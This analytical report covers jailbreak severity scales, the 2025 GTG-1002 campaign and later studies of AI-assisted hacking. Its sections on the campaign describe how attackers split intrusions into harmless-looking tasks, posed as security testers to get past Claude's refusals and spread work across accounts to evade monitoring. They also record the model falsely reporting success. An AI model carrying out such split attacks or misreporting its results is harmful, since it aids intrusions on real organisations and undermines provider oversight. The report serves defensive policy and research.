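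The scale makes more sense for split tasks if the assessor scores the assembled result. The gain is then whatever the attacker can do with all the answers that they couldn't do before. Anthropic's draft partly supports this approach because it allows assessors to raise the level for jailbreaks that are worse in combination, although that rule is meant for separate findings. The draft also lowers the gain score if users need expertise to decide which outputs to use, since they are then supplying judgement that the model was supposed to replace. Someone who plans a split and checks every piece supplies that judgement, so a split task should usually score lower on gain than getting the same exploit in one answer.

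The scores on the other axes depend on what counts as the technique. A plan for one particular vulnerability has almost no breadth, and nobody else knows it. The general idea of splitting a task applies to any number of targets, and researchers have published papers on it since 2023, so it would score near the maximum on both breadth and discoverability. Ease of weaponization would be low for a person who has to plan, test and assemble the parts, but higher if another AI model can do this work, as GPT-4o did when it planned the tasks in DecompBench.

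*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can get hold of it. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Depth would be useful for split tasks because it gives more weight to a technique that keeps working over many steps, but it wouldn't capture a user who opens a new conversation for each part.

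### Who does the scoring

CNAS also wants the US government to run a permanent process for reported jailbreaks, in which officials would reproduce each one and test it on models from across the industry. Anthropic did much the same in June, but only after the controls took effect. If a neutral tester had done this before June 12, the government would at least have known that cheaper models could find the same flaws.

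Neutrality matters because developers have an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale will have a credibility problem if the companies whose models it rates maintain it, and favours an independent body such as the security organisation OWASP. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project. The testing organisation FAR.AI has long-standing contacts at the leading laboratories, but Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the laboratories dispute the severity of its findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

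Resilient Cyber also criticizes Anthropic's scale by comparing it to CVSS, the system that security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. CVSS scores don't account for where the vulnerable software runs or whether anyone is attacking it, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on them. Anthropic's scale has similar gaps. The same jailbreak is a minor nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious threat in an agent that can change a company's live systems, but the scale's four axes don't account for what the model has access to.

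The scale may since have moved beyond Anthropic. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match the first three axes of the July draft, so the proposal looks like a continuation of it. It has wider backing, since the Forum's members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Anthropic and Amazon. But all six are AI developers, so they would still be helping to write the rules for rating their own failures.

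## The 2025 espionage campaign that gave Claude Code its attacks in pieces

Nine months before Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards, a group of hackers used Claude to break into real organisations, giving it the work in pieces. This is probably the best-known use of split requests in a real attack, though nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on November 13. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for groups it has observed abusing AI.) The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government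 agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the targets. Over the ten days after the discovery, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs. They connected it to standard, mostly open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

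Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the campaign under oath at a congressional hearing in December 2025. He gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team, with one person managing it. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

### How the group organised the work

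The group built software to run the campaign. A person entered a target, and the software sent Claude a series of technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked. Separate instances of the model, which Anthropic calls sub-agents, carried out these tasks. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the instance doing it lacked the context that would have revealed an attack. The software tracked each attack's progress, collected results from many sessions and used them to choose the next requests. Unlike the planner in the DecompBench experiment, it could therefore adapt to what it found.

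People made the main decisions:

| Stage | The model's work | The person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost none | Chose the target and started the software |
| Surveying the target | Listed its systems and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen passwords |
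| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to copy out |

According to Anthropic's summary post of the same name (2025), there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report includes two timed examples. In one, the model spent one to four hours getting from a first scan to a foothold in the network, while the person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes.

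By those timings, people did about 3–5% of the work, well below the 10–20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Either the examples are unusual or the larger figure, which Anthropic doesn't define, measures something other than time. Graham described the model's 80–90% once as a share of the campaign's tasks and once as a share of the work that previously required humans.

The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

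### The division of the work and the false claim

Anthropic gives two reasons why Claude went along with the attacks. The group divided the work into pieces, and its operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. It is hard to tell how much each tactic contributed.

Anthropic's accounts differ in emphasis. In the full report, the company writes that "the key was role-play", meaning the lie. In the summary post, it first describes how the group split up the work, then mentions the lie. In a written statement to Congress, Graham wrote that the group lied "in some instances" and, once the model had complied, spread the work over many accounts. Graham also mentioned a third factor, a private network that hid where the traffic came from.

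Outside accounts vary too. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) treats splitting the work and lying as methods the group used in different cases. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne mentions only the lie (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

Graham's order of events suggests that the two methods worked on different safeguards, so the group probably needed both. The lie would have mattered most against the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because the model might still help someone who appeared to be an authorised tester. Spreading the work over many accounts would have done more against Anthropic's monitoring, because no single account contained the whole attack.

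Some evidence suggests that dividing the tasks could have avoided many refusals even without lying to the model. If the group lied only in some instances, the model presumably did other tasks without being lied to, though these may have been the most innocent ones. Dividing the tasks also removed most refusals in DecompBench, which did not rely on a claim to be a security firm, although the planner disguised some of the parts.

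But the DecompBench tasks mostly used workplace software as its makers intended. GTG-1002 also needed exploits for live systems, tests of stolen passwords and a new account that would let it back in later. Such tasks look legitimate only as part of an authorised penetration test. The false claim made them look authorised, which dividing the attack into smaller tasks would not have done.

Some of the pieces were large. If one instance did all the work in the first timed example, it had a record of most of an intrusion. The model also kept notes on each attack from start to finish, so at least some instances had far more information than a single innocent step would provide.

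It isn't clear what divided the attacks into tasks. In one passage of the full report, Anthropic says Claude did. In the next, it describes Claude as carrying out tasks inside a larger automated system that managed the attack. If an instance of Claude did the dividing, the division can't have hidden the attack from that instance, and the lie becomes more important.

Dividing the work may have helped the attackers get Claude to do tasks for which the lie was a poor excuse. A real tester would seldom have a reason to sort a client's data by its value to a spy, but an instance that received only the data and a request to sort it might have had no sign that anything was wrong.

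On balance, the evidence shows that splitting up the work and falsely claiming to be testers were together enough to get past Claude's safeguards in September 2025, but not that splitting alone would have been enough. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the recorded tasks without the false claim and counting the refusals. It has not published such a test, or how often the model refused the original requests. The result would apply only to the 2025 safeguards. Fable's classifiers now block penetration testing as a category, so an unverified user gains much less by claiming to be a tester.

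### Invented findings and a low success rate

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it had reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check every claimed result, which used up some of the time the model had saved them. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

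Dividing the work may have made the problem worse, because an instance that has only one piece can't check its answer against the rest. Splitting had a similar drawback in the question tests by Brown and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't make this connection, though, and models also invent things when they have the whole task.

Most of the attempted intrusions failed. A commentary in SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10–17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. Ars Technica asks whether the group would have done better with more traditional methods. Nobody can tell from the published evidence, because it includes no comparable campaign without AI. For the same reason, it is unclear whether breaking into three or more well-defended organisations is a good result for a spy agency.

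The estimate of a ten-person team describes an amount of labour, and doesn't mean that the group broke into anything it couldn't have reached by hiring ten more people. Graham told Congress that the campaign applied existing techniques at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. Claude Code therefore seems to have helped mainly with speed and staffing, at least for a group that was already skilled.

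### How the campaign came to light

The amount of activity eventually gave the group away. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have matched. (The summary post originally gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.)

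Graham explained that Anthropic runs several automated systems to spot suspicious activity. They include classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise malicious material. Within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, one of these systems raised an alarm and people investigated.

Discovery took two weeks, which is a long time when an attacker works that fast. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, asked why it had taken so long. Graham pointed to the hidden origin of the traffic, the harmless-looking pieces and the attacker's lie. So splitting up the attack probably delayed its discovery but didn't prevent it.

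Anthropic has not disclosed which system flagged the campaign or why. A classifier may have caught one unusually revealing request, which would be a success for screening requests individually, or a rule may have responded to days of rapid activity, which would be a success for stateful monitoring. Anthropic's wording suggests the second. If so, a group that worked more slowly might have stayed hidden for longer, though it would also have lost much of the speed that made Claude useful.

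After the discovery, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate operations spread across many accounts. Magaziner suggested a simpler remedy, which was to instantly flag any request for a model to find the requester's own vulnerabilities. That rule would also flag the maintainer of the image library whenever they asked for a security review.

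### Criticism of the evidence

Many security researchers objected that the report contained nothing they could check. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can search for in their own networks. Anthropic published none, and Murray points out that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them.

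An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn complained that the report didn't identify the tools, the kind of information stolen or who was at risk. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes this complaint and contrasts the report with one from the security firm Volexity a month earlier. Volexity also described a suspected China-linked group using language models, but published its indicators.

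Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later said the recipients included rival AI developers. Private sharing helps some defenders but doesn't let independent researchers test Anthropic's account. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information.

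Publishing the indicators might not have helped defenders much. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who criticised their absence, also argued that existing detection systems would probably catch the open-source tools the group used. His argument is a reason to doubt that the campaign was technically new, but not that it happened.

### Criticism of the autonomy claim

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations.

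This partly misreads the figure. Anthropic estimated the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it completed. A model can fail repeatedly and still do most of the work. The attackers also encountered hallucinations, and used software and human checking to cope with them. But Tentler's scepticism is reasonable, because Anthropic published no records of the model at work.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were. Graham repeated the main estimates in testimony a month later without giving the counts behind them, so most of these questions remain open.

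Klein conceded part of the point, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's summary post, which called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the phrase "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which fits Klein's description better. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly said that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work to AI, but that people still directed key elements.

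### Doubts about the attribution and the motive

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but did not explain how it reached that conclusion. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, criticised accusations made without evidence. The SC Media commentary noted that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time.

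Klein and Graham later gave some reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. Its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Its members also kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped work at weekends and on Chinese holidays, though another group could imitate that schedule. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest evidence, but Anthropic has not made it public.

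Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they may have wanted to be noticed. Graham thought they probably chose Claude simply because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. The attribution matters here mainly because it bears on how much skill and money it takes to split an attack into separate requests. A well-funded state group could afford to build the software, so its success doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same.

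Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence. Anthropic did have a political interest in the case, which Graham used in Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Meta had an interest too, as a developer of open-weight models. Anthropic also had a reason not to invent the case, since it was admitting that hackers had used its own product to break into technology companies and government agencies, and it sells that product to such customers.

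### The limits of one company's records

Anthropic has the group's requests and Claude's answers, so it can describe well what the group asked Claude to do, but it knows less about what the group did elsewhere. It estimated how the work was split between Claude and people from the pace, volume and pattern of activity on its own service. That activity would reveal little about the hours people spent writing software, checking stolen passwords by hand or reading the results, so the human share was probably larger than the estimated 10–20%.

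Several later documents discuss the campaign, but they add limited independent confirmation. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry called *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but its descriptions of the techniques cite Anthropic's report. Graham's testimony was under oath, which makes a deliberate falsehood less likely, but it also drew on Anthropic's investigation.

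If Anthropic's account is broadly accurate, the case shows that an attacker could get a commercial model to carry out real intrusions by dividing the work and lying about its purpose. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Anthropic can report only the campaigns it notices, and the most successful split tasks would be the ones it missed. It also doesn't show how other companies' safeguards would have performed. Anthropic thinks the same patterns probably exist across the leading models, but acknowledges that it can observe only the use of Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. That makes GTG-1002 look less like an exception, although this evidence also comes from Anthropic's own records.

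## What records of banned accounts show about the skill required

A state-backed group can pay people to plan an attack, build the software that divides it into ordinary coding requests, and check the model's output. How far a less trained person could get depends on how much of this work AI can take over. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares AI models to the ready-made tools used by "script kiddies", attackers who do damage with programs they could not have written. It also says the models still work better when skilled attackers use them.

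Exploit work split into ordinary coding requests takes three kinds of skill, and a person may have one without the others. To attack the image library from the earlier example, someone would need enough security knowledge to decide what to ask for once the program had crashed. Skill at directing AI agents would help them supply the right files and context and keep a long job on course. They would also need to judge results well enough to notice a wrong answer before building on it. A web developer who works with coding agents every day may be very good at directing them and know almost nothing about memory errors.

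### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest set of records comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

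| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for an attack. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and the final damage together made up only 8.7% of the observations. The figures are indirect evidence about exploits, because an exploit is often used to start malware, which is the program that then does the harm.

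Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person seemed to pose, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They added the parts instead of multiplying so that an account could still score above zero if one part was zero, for example if someone built working malware but investigators knew of no victim. The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well.

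The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better models could have contributed too, since the score includes the model's share of the work and a later model might have given more useful help with the same request. But people's requests also changed. Observed use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while observed use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues report that more people of low and moderate skill were using Claude in live operations.

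### The weak link between skill and risk

The risk score included a rating of each person's technical sophistication. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between that rating and the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

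That small gap shows that a lack of training didn't stop people from trying many techniques with Claude's help, but not that they succeeded. A beginner who asks for malware, a way to hide it and a way to steal passwords with it has used several techniques, even if the program never works on a real victim. Skilled people may also do more of the work by hand or with other tools, which would lower the number of techniques recorded for them.

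The way accounts got into the study could make skill look less important than it is. Anthropic is likely to notice an account if a known, capable group runs it or if it does something alarming. Unskilled people who do little harm are easier to miss, or may leave too little detail to classify. Their absence leaves fewer cases where low skill goes with low risk, which weakens the correlation between skill and risk.

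Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous people now stand out by their scaffolding, the software they build around a model so it can link the stages of an attack. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. It received the maximum risk score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. But Anthropic says the group's software took a lot of human work to build, so the skill required had largely shifted from breaking into computers to engineering. The need for engineering skill would still keep beginners out, unless someone else had already published the software.

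### The cases in the September 2026 report

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this had happened. At least two of the operations it described used attack frameworks that anyone can download. The table lists five of its cyber cases.

| Case | People involved | The models' work | The people's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for flaws in security products, wrote exploits and tested them | The targets, a test lab and some hands-on intrusions |
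| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped write an exploit, surveyed targets and vetted findings | The political targets and the design of the tools |
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking operators with apparent state links | Ran phishing and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Each choice of target, and changes to the workflows |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Explored unfamiliar systems and extracted data | General goals, stolen credentials and extortion demands |
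| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal with earlier intrusions | Surveyed and attacked targets in parallel, then retested the findings | The list of targets and the limits of each job |

These people used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, so the cases show what people could do with weaker models and weaker safeguards. Fable had been public for less than three months when the report's coverage ended in August.

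GTG-10007 is the most relevant case for exploit development. The group targeted about fifty organisations and kept a search for vulnerabilities running while its members were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Separately, the group used its own lab to confirm several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. A lead agent divided some of the reconnaissance and intrusion work among other agents, so the operators didn't have to plan every piece themselves.

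CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the exploit operation as the work of two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic's report says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, and it doesn't give the size of the group. The two weren't beginners, since both were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. Setting up the lab also took some knowledge, but it then made the answers much easier to judge, because the operators could see whether an exploit worked on the test copy.

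The case of GTG-50029, a hacktivist, is better evidence that one person can now do the work of several. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data. Much of the campaign used access keys stolen from other people.

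Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced threats, but it gives few details about what this person could do beforehand. Someone who recognised a promising flaw, set up a test for it and designed several custom tools may already have been a good programmer.

### Whether sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers

The cases in Anthropic's report support the claim that sophisticated attacks now need fewer people, which is narrower than the report's heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The attackers in these cases were already experienced, and they got more done. GTG-20006 looks like a state espionage service, GTG-50020 had already broken into hotel-booking and financial companies, and ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts.

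The ShinyHunters cases come closest to supporting Anthropic's wording of the claim. Anthropic writes that the operators very often may not have understood the systems they were in and left the details to the model. In one breach, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The operators were also careless in ways that an expert would probably avoid, and one exposed the address of their own server. But they had another kind of expertise, since they knew what stolen data was worth and how to extort money for it.

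People also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, choosing the targets, reviewing the results and working out how to profit. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get hold of an unreleased Claude model, its most ambitious goal, and failed.

A case from outside Anthropic also supports the claim. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), Amazon investigated a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical ability who used several commercial AI services. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, the attacker compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on well-known techniques, so the case shows how widely an unskilled person can spread a simple attack. It is much weaker evidence that the same person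 could write an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw.

### The people missing from the records

As with the 2025 campaign, Anthropic can report only what it noticed, and the people who split their tasks well enough to escape notice were probably more skilled than average. The records also leave out beginners who tried something, got nowhere and gave up before anyone noticed, so they can't be used to work out a success rate for people of a given skill level.

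For the September report, Anthropic narrowed the cases further, to the most notable and novel activity it had found, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases are useful evidence of what is possible, but they don't reliably show what the usual attacker can do.

Both sets of records also cover only Anthropic's service, so they omit attacks carried out with an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributed their lower cost largely to ready-made frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It also said that the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new, and that the tools gave them no capability they would typically lack.

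### Trials with novices and experts

Experiments avoid the problem of studying only people who were caught. In the most careful one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave 157 people security challenges and randomly assigned half of them AI tools. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

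AI made little measurable difference to whether people could complete an attack from start to finish. On the easiest of three attack chains, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that AI helped them start more than finish.

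A few months later, the result looked out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

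Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems right for these challenges, though the second test included no novices. The challenges also removed most of the need for judgement. Each contained a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and finding it proved success. Nobody was defending the target. An attacker on a real network has to decide whether a finding is true, whether it is worth pursuing and whether the next step will raise an alarm.

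### Directing the model and checking its answers

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate security expertise from expertise with AI. The researchers followed 41 people through a 24-hour hacking contest with new challenges and recorded their conversations with an AI assistant. Among those with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 91% completed several challenges. Among those with little of either, 85% completed at most one. Only three participants had reasonable security knowledge and little AI expertise, and two of them also completed at most one.

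So skill with AI seems to make up for some missing security knowledge. But Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI. People with high scores had already practised this kind of work, so the measure partly reflects security experience as well as skill with AI.

Participants at every level showed poor judgement. Most had said beforehand that they liked to understand code before running it, but during the contest they typically ran whatever the assistant suggested and pasted back the result, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. People with little security knowledge got stuck on wrong ideas in the harder challenges. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly submitted the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked less often than novices' other attempts.

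The best autonomous agent, working without any of these people, scored enough points to come second in the contest. Its model calls cost about $96. On tasks with a clear test of success, an unskilled person may therefore get better results by letting the agent work alone than by trying to help it.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied how AI helps people work out what a program does without its source code, a narrower task that exploit writers often need to do. They had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse one program with AI help and another without. With AI, novices understood the program about twice as fast, which brought them up to the experts' level, while the experts gained little. The novices had two years of experience on average, so the result may not apply to complete beginners.

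Unlike in the contest, previous experience with AI made no measurable difference in this study, probably because most of the AI help came as ready-made functions, such as summarising a piece of code, which take little skill to use. Recognising wrong answers was harder. Three participants reported a vulnerability that didn't exist after the AI had suggested it, and they spent far longer than average on that code. They were not allowed to run the programs. In a lab like GTG-10007's, they would have discovered the mistake, provided they knew how to test for it.

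Evidence from bigger contests is harder to interpret because the teams chose whether to use AI. In one with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams, 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), on the same contest, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. A team's rank reflects its performance in the contest rather than its initial skill, so neither account shows who benefits most.

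At a later contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Strong teams may simply have been quicker to adopt agents.

Defenders get some of the same help. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes a study of 58 people who had to spot phishing messages or network intrusions. They did better with a model's help, and some of the improvement lasted when they went back to working alone.

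### Who plans the split

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues came closest to testing whether novices can use split requests. They divided eight small offensive tasks into harmless-looking steps, which experts checked. The ten models they tested rarely refused a step, even though they recognised the safety concerns when asked separately. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got about 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (plausible range 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, comparing results task by task, did not find a statistically significant difference.

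Weaker participants seemed to gain the most, closing nearly half the gap to the top performers. Some of that could be chance, because people who do badly on one task often do better on the next even without help. The larger limitation for exploit work is that the researchers had already divided the tasks for the novices, and that step takes the most security knowledge.

Agents can now split the work into pieces, as GTG-10007's did, but the agent that makes the plan has to be given the aim. A novice who leaves the planning to a guarded model therefore has to describe the whole job, which is the kind of request safeguards are best at catching. An expert can plan the work themselves and ask the model only for the pieces, so request-level safeguards probably hold back the least skilled people most.

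The trials are partly consistent with this. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. In the contest, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in conversations with people who had little AI expertise. One of these people asked outright for a target's social security number.

A novice could ask an open-weight model for the plan and send only the individual pieces to a stronger model with safeguards. The experiments by Brown and colleagues and by Kothamasu and colleagues worked much like this, with one model planning and another answering. The novice would need less security knowledge, but would still have to notice when the plan was wrong. The contest participants were bad at that even when they could see the whole task.

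## Which stages of an attack are hard to pass off as programming

Someone who gets a plan from an open-weight model still has to ask for each piece of the work, and some pieces resemble ordinary programming much more than others. Any programmer might ask a model to explain a crash, but few have a reason to ask for code that hides a program from antivirus software.

### What a provider can look for

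Four signs can separate legitimate work from hostile work, and a provider's view of them varies:

- The content of the code is what a program would do if someone ran it. The provider nearly always has this.
- The ownership of the target is whose program, machine or data the work affects. The provider may get a clue to this, for example when an agent connects to a named company's server.
- The authorisation is the permission that the owner has given. It is usually in a contract or an email that the provider never receives.
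- The sequence of actions is what came before and after a request. The provider can use it only for requests that it judges together.

The usual names for the stages of an attack come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October edition for company systems contains 227 techniques under 15 broad aims. MITRE wrote the catalogue for organisations that defend their own networks, so its detection advice covers what the target can observe. An AI provider can see the requests and the code but usually not the target's logs.

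The table runs roughly from the stage with the fewest signs to those with the most.

| Stage | What the provider can observe | What separates legitimate from hostile work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code, tracing crashes, writing tests | Source code, crash logs and test files | Almost nothing, since both sides need the same answers |
| Developing an exploit | Code that takes control of a program | Authorisation; the content shows only that it is an exploit |
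| Acting against live systems | Addresses, commands and replies, if the model runs the commands | Ownership of the systems, and authorisation |
| Using stolen credentials | Logins, and sometimes where the password came from | Authorisation, though the sequence may show that it is missing |
| Evading security software | Code or commands that hide activity or weaken protection | Mostly the content |
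| Removing data | What the model copies, how much, and where to | Ownership of the data and the destination, and the sequence |

Providers' rules follow a similar order. In June 2026, OpenAI let ordinary users review and patch code, let verified users validate vulnerabilities and analyse malware, and reserved a specialised model for exploit development and penetration testing. Its Cyber Abuse Policy forbids credential theft, evasion, lateral movement and data exfiltration. Anthropic's four categories follow much the same order. But these rules reflect the harm each company expects as well as what it can detect, and the companies don't always agree. OpenAI grouped threat hunting (searching a network for intruders) with exploit development, while Anthropic lists it as benign.

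### Work on one's own copy of a program

Anyone who downloads the image library from the earlier example can crash it, trace the fault and attack it on their own computer. The copy is theirs and they need nobody's permission, so ownership and authorisation don't help distinguish an attack from ordinary programming. The order of the requests doesn't help much either, because a maintainer also goes from a crash to its cause and then to a file that reproduces it. The only remaining clue is the content of the code, which stays ordinary until someone asks for code that takes control of the program.

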